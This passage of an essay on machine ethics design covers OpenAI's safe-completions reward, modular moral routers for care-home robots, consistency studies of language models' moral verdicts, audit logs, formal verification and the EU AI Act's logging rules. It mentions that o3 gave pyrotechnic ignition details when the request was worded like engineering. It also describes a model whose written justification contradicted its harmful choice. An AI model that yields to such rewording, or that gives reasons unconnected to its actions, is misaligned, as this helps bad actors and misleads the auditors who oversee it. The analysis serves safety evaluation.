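Routing is fragile when it depends on how a request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 was given two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was worded slightly more suspiciously. Someone with a bad purpose could therefore get the details by sounding like an engineer, while a fireworks technician who phrased the request clumsily would be refused.

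A model trained with the new method, safe-completions, can answer fully, give only general information that stays within the rules, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how helpful the response is (h) and another how well it complies with OpenAI's safety policy (s), both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s.

A helpful answer can do what the user asked or support the user's wellbeing in another way. The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to the care-home resident's question about her sleeping tablets.

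| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dangerous number | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Asks how she is feeling and offers to fetch a nurse | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The best response doesn't depend on knowing why she asked. If she wants to avoid an accident, a nurse can explain her prescription, and if she is thinking of killing herself, the robot hasn't told her the number.

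Multiplying the scores doesn't make safety an absolute limit, however. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets a reward of 0.72, slightly more than the fully safe response in the table. Only a safety score of zero rules out any reward, however helpful the response is. How severely the safety model scores small violations determines whether the language model learns to commit them for the sake of helpfulness.

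OpenAI compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. In one test, three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the safe-completions version as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completions answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. GPT-5 did better than o3 by similar margins, but those models differ in many other ways.

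The failures also became less serious. On prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completions version did slightly worse than its counterpart on clearly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

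OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, and one of the measures favours that method. On clearly malicious prompts, automated helpfulness ratings rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives 1 to a flat refusal and 2 to safety education, so a model gains a point just by adding safety advice to its refusal. The human reviewers didn't use that scale, so their preference is better evidence.

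This method still involves classification. Every safety-related prompt in training belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own policy. If a user clearly states a harmful intention, the model should refuse to give information that it would otherwise provide. Judging the model's answer also requires knowing the situation, since a sentence about tablets that is harmless to a pharmacist may be dangerous to a patient.

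The method is best suited to preventing harm that an answer itself can cause. It would help much less with the resident who sends back her lunch three days running, because "Of course, I'll take that away" is a safe reply. A reward for supporting her wellbeing might encourage the robot to ask whether she is ill, but only if whatever scores the answer has detected the pattern. The method also wouldn't settle what to tell the widow, since both the truth about her husband and a comforting evasion could comply with the safety policy.

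### Company policy and virtue

The age system's protections for teenagers do not apply to a teenager it misclassifies as an adult. Stenseke's design has the same weakness. In both designs, the first classification determines what the later parts can do, and the person concerned may not know they have been classified.

Sending a message to the wrong language model usually does less damage than sending a situation to the wrong virtue network. Unlike an honesty network, a general-purpose chat model can answer honestly, comfort someone and warn of danger, sometimes in the same reply. If the router misses a user's distress, the default model may still respond to it, just as ChatGPT responded to the tester's age without changing her account. The choice of model affects how well the system handles distress, but it doesn't exclude compassion from the decision.

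The two designs also get their priorities from different places. Stenseke's agent learns from feedback, whereas OpenAI decides what its systems should protect and writes the policies. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* states that when its principles conflict, teen safety comes before privacy and freedom. This resembles the fixed hierarchy that Stenseke considers for conflicts between virtues, and it is just as easy to check. But a company has its own reasons for such a ranking, and Fowler reports that OpenAI faces at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. Following a rule that protects the company doesn't make the chatbot kind, though the rule may also protect teenagers.

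Age is also much easier to label than the virtue a message calls for, because OpenAI can check a predicted age against the user's date of birth, while no document records whether a message called for honesty or compassion. Even a correct age doesn't fully settle how much protection a user should get. A sheltered 19-year-old may need more protection than a confident 17-year-old, but a system that predicts both ages correctly will still give the extra safeguards to the 17-year-old.

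## Consistency, transparency and audit

Unlike an age limit, the boundaries between a moral router's classes depend on scores hidden inside the machine. Some people still hope that modular design will make a machine's moral decisions more consistent, more transparent and easier to audit.

### Two widows and a threshold

Suppose two widows with dementia ask a care-home robot where their husbands are, on the same evening and in nearly the same words. The router scores the first question 0.49 for distress and 0.51 for information, and the second the other way round. Hard routing sends the first question to the honesty module, and the robot tells the woman that her husband is dead. It sends the second to the compassion module, and the robot asks the other woman what her husband was like.

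Each module treated like cases alike, since the honesty module would have told both women and the compassion module would have told neither. An engineer who tested the modules separately would miss the inconsistency, because it lies in the choice between them.

The gap of 0.02 may not reflect a difference between the women. Suppose background noise and small variations in wording give the distress score a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A question with an average score of 0.51 would then score below 0.5 about 42% of the time. The same widow asking the same question could be told one day that her husband is dead and invited the next day to reminisce about him.

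Undivided systems have boundaries too, because any machine that chooses between distinct responses has to switch from one to another somewhere. The importance of a boundary depends on how much changes there. In the earlier table of invented losses, a full answer had a loss of 4 if the resident was distressed, and comforting her had a loss of 2 if she only wanted information. If she is in no danger and the robot can choose only between these two responses, minimising expected loss makes it switch when the probability of distress is one third, where both responses have an expected loss of about 1.33. Hard routing switches at one half, where the full answer has an expected loss of 2 and comforting has an expected loss of 1. Residents just on the information side of that line therefore get a response with about twice the expected loss of the alternative.

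Passing close calls to a nurse makes the jump in behaviour smaller. If the robot calls a nurse whenever the distress score is between 0.4 and 0.6, it has two boundaries instead of one, but at each it switches between a module and a cautious default rather than between two modules with opposite responses. The nurses then have to be consistent with each other, and experienced carers disagree about the widow's question.

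### Changing only what shouldn't matter

A tester can measure consistency by changing only the morally irrelevant details of a case and checking whether the decision changes. In the widow's case, these details might include her name, the weather or the colour of her coat. The test suits cases like hers because it doesn't require agreement on the right label. If the robot tells her the truth when her coat is blue and comforts her with a lie when it is green, something is wrong with the robot, even if Kantians and utilitarians disagree about whether it should lie.

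Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran such tests in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged who was at fault. In a smaller test, the researchers changed the instructions but not the posts.

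| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | Removing a sentence or changing the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | Adding that everyone supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system message | 22.5% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
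| No instructions | Giving the model only the post | 55.0% |

Some of these changes are morally relevant. One of the persuasive cues is an admission that the narrator has reacted this way before, which is evidence that may justify a different verdict. The last figure is less reliable than the others because the models, without instructions, gave open-ended advice, and another model had to infer the verdict from it. When two people did the same for a sample, they agreed only 66% of the time.

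Irrelevant surface details probably do have a small effect on the models' verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat it as noise because the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of unchanged posts. That figure isn't comparable with the 7.5% for surface details, because it counts every post on which any of three runs differed, while the 7.5% compares a single run with the majority of three. By a rough calculation for posts with two competing verdicts, chance alone would produce a difference of only about 3% to 5.5% when a single run is compared with the majority. The effect of point of view may be smaller than it looks, since the models got differently worded instructions for the retold stories, and changing the instructions alone had almost as large an effect.

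Verdicts were least stable when the models blamed everyone or no one. Changes to the posts altered about half of these verdicts, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed only the other person. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30.2% for "no one". In one post, a man asked whether he had been wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him.

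Reasoning models were no steadier. Four of them, all now more than a year old, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on a related sample.

The effect of the instructions is a problem for developers who build a router from a language model. Asking for the label before the explanation produces a different router from asking for the explanation first, but developers are unlikely to think of the order as a moral choice.

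However, consistent answers are not necessarily good ones. A router that sent every case to the honesty module would never change its label under any test. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) give a less trivial example in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They had a small version of Google's Gemma 4 write competing arguments about dilemmas from classic novels, then rewarded it for the arguments it judged better. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time after.

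The trained model's moral judgement didn't improve in the same way. It sided with whichever party was telling the story in 44.0% of disputes, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A model can therefore become more consistent under one kind of change while remaining just as inconsistent under another, so a tester who varies only the order of the options may greatly overestimate its consistency.

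### Steadiness without a router

An undivided language model has no separate router, so it cannot treat the two widows differently because of a threshold between labels. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *CORDA* on whether such models are more consistent when the framing changes. They gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, each with a fixed list of actions and consequences. In some tests, the prompt also ranked the moral rules the model had to follow. One ranking put minimising harm to humans first.

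Four of the dilemmas involve the same trade of one life for five:

- pulling a lever to redirect a trolley
- pushing a man in front of the trolley
- throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat
- killing a healthy patient for his organs

All ten models pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. Nine of the ten declined to push the man in more than half of their runs, even when instructed to. Compliance also fell sharply in the lifeboat and transplant cases.

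This is inconsistent only if the differences between the dilemmas don't matter morally. Under the ranking in the prompt they don't, so the models failed to follow it. But many people think that killing a patient for his organs is much worse than redirecting a trolley, and they can consistently treat the two cases differently. CORDA is therefore a better test of whether a model can follow a stated ranking than of whether it treats like cases alike.

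The ability to follow a ranking still matters to a designer who wants to replace separate modules with one model and a written list of priorities. Singh and colleagues found that models chose the wrong action both with and without the ranking in 14.0% to 27.4% of the combinations of dilemma and ranking, depending on the model. Some of these failures might be due to the wording of the prompts, and larger models might do better.

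Singh and colleagues tested framing more directly by wording each dilemma in two ways, one that called for an urgent decision and one that invited reflection, but they don't report results for each wording. They leave morally irrelevant cues to future work, and they tested no modular system. CORDA gives no reason to think that undivided models are immune to framing, but it can't show that a routed design would be less sensitive to it. A router built from a language model would presumably share the model's sensitivity to wording and add a routing threshold.

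A fair comparison would give both designs the same pairs of cases and count how often the action changed. A change of module shouldn't count by itself, because two modules may well choose the same response.

### What a useful record holds

A modular machine can at least record the points where its decision might have gone differently. The table shows an invented example of such a record for the resident's question about her sleeping tablets.

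| Entry | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her words, the conversation so far, the time (02:10) | Whether the router had the information it needed |
| Class scores | Information 0.60, distress 0.30, danger 0.10 | How close the choice was |
| Module and version | Honesty module 3.2, chosen by router 5.1 | Which software to test |
| Action | Stated the dangerous number | What the robot did |
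| Reason | "Resident requested medication information" | What the robot treated as relevant |

An auditor needs the class scores to tell a classification made with a score of 0.51 from one made with a score of 0.99. Developers may be tempted to leave them out of the records, since the robot has no further use for them once it has chosen a module. The records of the two widows would then show only "information" for one and "distress" for the other, and an auditor would assume that the women had behaved differently.

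The version numbers matter because a learning module changes with experience. If the honesty module has had a month of feedback since the night in question, testing today's version won't show what the old one would have done. Developers therefore need to keep copies of the old versions as well as their numbers.

### Why the module's name is not a reason

The record shows that the honesty module answered because the router selected it, but not why the router did so. The class scores explain the selection only partly, because the investigator still has to find out why "information" scored 0.60. A trained router has too many weights for anyone to work that out by reading them.

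Stenseke concedes that the lack of explainability in neural networks is a critical issue for his design, and says that the workings of a very large agent could be as opaque as a human brain. In the worst case, the agent would behave immorally and nobody could understand why. He is unsure whether the problem can ever be solved completely, though he thinks some current research is promising.

His modular layout still helps a little, because it replaces one opaque network with several smaller ones, and an engineer can see which one was used. But the router's choice of network, which is the most important choice in the widow's case, comes with no explanation.

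A written reason may not help an auditor, because a language model can produce a reason that has little to do with its choice. In one of CORDA's dilemmas, a fire in a tall building threatens four prototype robots and a maintenance worker. The model Command-R 7B had instructions to put human safety first, but it chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots. It justified this as prioritising human life because the robots could help with future rescues. An auditor who searched the records for the required priority would have found it stated there, even though the choice went against it.

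The model's full reasoning may not be available to audit. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, notes that the visible "thinking" of closed models tends to be a generated summary of their actual reasoning.

*MOREBENCH* offers a way to grade moral reasons without agreeing on the verdict. For 1,000 scenarios, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, most of them points that an answer should include. In a check on 30 scenarios, strong arguments for opposite conclusions got almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. A care home could use such criteria to grade its robot's reasons about the widow even if the staff never agreed on whether to tell her.

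But such a grade measures how good the stated reasons are, not whether they led to the action. Fluent arguments can also mislead. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to argue better, it used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, but its judgments didn't improve.

An explicit chain of reasons is more informative when the machine actually derives its action from the chain, as Jahn and colleagues intend GRACE to do. In the tablets case, such a chain might run as follows:

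1. The resident has asked about her medication.
2. Residents have a right to information about their medication.
3. Nothing suggests a risk of harm.
4. The robot should therefore answer.

An investigator can dispute any of these steps and would probably start with the third. But the chain doesn't show why the system failed to detect the risk. Because it treats each fact as either present or absent, it also doesn't show how close the system came to detecting the risk. The router's score of 0.10 for danger preserves that information, so the scores are worth recording even in a system that reasons explicitly.

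### Rerunning a failed case

If the system keeps good records, an engineer can rerun a failed case with one thing changed. Suppose the router labelled the widow's question "information", the honesty module produced a blunt reply that her husband was dead, and the staff agree that the compassion module should have handled it. The engineer loads the software versions used in the original case, enters the recorded input, and changes the label to "distress".

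| Original label | Response with the correct label | Probable fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Good | Router |
| Wrong | Bad | Router and module |
| Right | Bad, as before | Module |

It helps to know how many failures of each kind to expect. Suppose the router is right 95% of the time, the modules are right 97% of the time when they get the correct cases, the two kinds of error are independent, and every misrouted case fails. The whole machine is then right in

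0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215

or 92.15% of cases. In 10,000 cases it fails 785 times. The reruns would trace 485 of those failures to the router alone, 285 to a module alone, and 15 to both. A perfect router would raise the machine's accuracy to 97%, while perfect modules would raise it only to 95%. The engineer should therefore probably start with the router, unless the modules' mistakes are much more harmful.

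The assumption of independence makes little difference. The machine would be right 92% of the time if the router's errors and the modules' errors never coincided, and 95% of the time if the router also misrouted every case that a module would get wrong. The assumption that every misrouted case fails is pessimistic, since some misrouting is harmless. If 40% of misrouted cases turned out well, the machine would be right 94.15% of the time. A greater danger is that the modules' 97% comes from tidy test cases and doesn't hold in a real corridor at night.

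The rerun also has limits. It needs a correct label, which staff may be unable to agree on. It also shows only the robot's next response. If the robot had begun differently, the widow would have given different replies, which no record contains.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used a similar method on a system that wrote captions for photographs. The system's first component listed words for what was in the picture. The second turned those words into possible captions without access to the picture, and the third chose the best caption. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers paid people online to correct the output of each component, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

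| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of words | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The experiment showed that improving the list of words did not help more than improving the final choice, contrary to what the system's designers had assumed. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which seems cheap for finding out where to direct months of engineering.

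Some corrections made the captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly included "computer" in its list. When people removed the word, the second component, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, produced a caption about a person instead. Across all the photographs, correcting only the activity words slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%.

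Faults can interact in the care home too. Suppose the router has been sending distressed residents to the honesty module for months. The honesty module has learned from their reactions to break bad news fairly gently, while the compassion module has had almost no practice. When the engineer reruns the widow's case with the label "distress", the compassion module says something clumsy. The rerun shows that the router and the compassion module both perform badly, but it doesn't show that the module is clumsy only because the router sent it so few cases to learn from.

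If the engineer corrects the router first, the robot will get worse, because distressed residents will no longer be sent to the module that had learned to handle them. Correcting the compassion module first will change nothing that residents notice. The engineer has to correct both together to find the improvement. Testing every combination is easy with two components, but ten components have 1,024 combinations.

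### What formal proofs cover

A rerun tests one case at a time. Formal verification aims to prove that a program meets a precise requirement in every situation its mathematical model allows. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied this method to a consequence engine, a kind of ethical governor that predicts the outcome of each available action and keeps those that are least bad for people. They used model checking, in which a computer searches every possible run of a program for one that breaks the requirement.

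In Dennis and colleagues' example, two people may walk into a hole, and the robot can divert them by getting in their way. The engine scores each person's predicted outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision with the robot and 10 for a fall into the hole, so the robot will bump into someone if that prevents a fall. Because model checking needs a finite number of states, they replaced the physical world with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

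They couldn't prove that nobody would fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. For each person h, they did prove the following:

□(B(r, danger(h)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h))) → □¬B(r, h(hole))

The square means "always", and B(r, …) means that the robot r believes what follows. In words, if the robot believes that someone is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen into the hole.

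This requirement concerns only the robot's beliefs, and in the simulation those beliefs were always true. A real robot might mistake a person for a coat stand and so not believe that anyone was in danger. The person could then fall into the hole without the robot breaking the requirement.

The physical version of the experiment shows how much a proof can leave out. In the model, one of the two people never fell into the hole, but in earlier trials with small wheeled robots playing all the parts, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in only about 58% of runs. The two versions also scored actions differently, so perception isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. But the physical results depended partly on noise and on whether the robot had time to reach people, neither of which affected the robot in the grid.

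Researchers have since verified other systems. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) covers a smart home, a robot near a person who is approaching a hazard, and an unmanned aircraft. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) proposes describing ethical decisions with Petri nets, which are mathematical diagrams of states and transitions. It also cites the older ethical Turing test, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This test serves a different purpose from a proof, which can show that a program meets its requirement but not that the requirement is a good one.

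For the care-home robot, a proof might show that no module ever outputs a dangerous dose, or that the protection module always runs when the router outputs "danger". It couldn't show that the router outputs "danger" whenever a resident is in danger, because that would require a mathematical description of everything a person in danger might say.

### Black boxes and legal logs

In 2017 Alan Winfield, one of the designers of the consequence engine, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the box should also record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for a governor that applies explicit rules, but the internal states of a neural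 router are long lists of numbers that the investigator would still have to interpret.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) presents a draft standard for a device that securely records a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. The device is intended for near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes a trial of the investigation process. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the witnesses and studying the black box data. Interviews are useful because the box can't record what the robot's sensors miss.

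Limited storage makes the least noticeable moral errors hard to audit. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a box that overwrites all but the most recent data. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and some car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Neither would hold the full record of the resident who sent back her lunch three days running, since the data on the first two trays would already be gone. Nobody would have thought to save the data, because nothing that looked like an accident had happened. A longer record would help, but it would also contain weeks of residents' private conversations. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* lists the time window and privacy among the questions that still need research.

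Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, though, the Act doesn't require entries such as class scores, module versions or reasons, so a log might comply and still be of little use to someone investigating a misrouted case.

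The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act's list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, but not care homes as such. A router that infers distress from a resident's face or tone of voice would therefore probably have to keep logs from December 2027, while one that uses only a transcript of her words might not, even if it makes the same mistakes.
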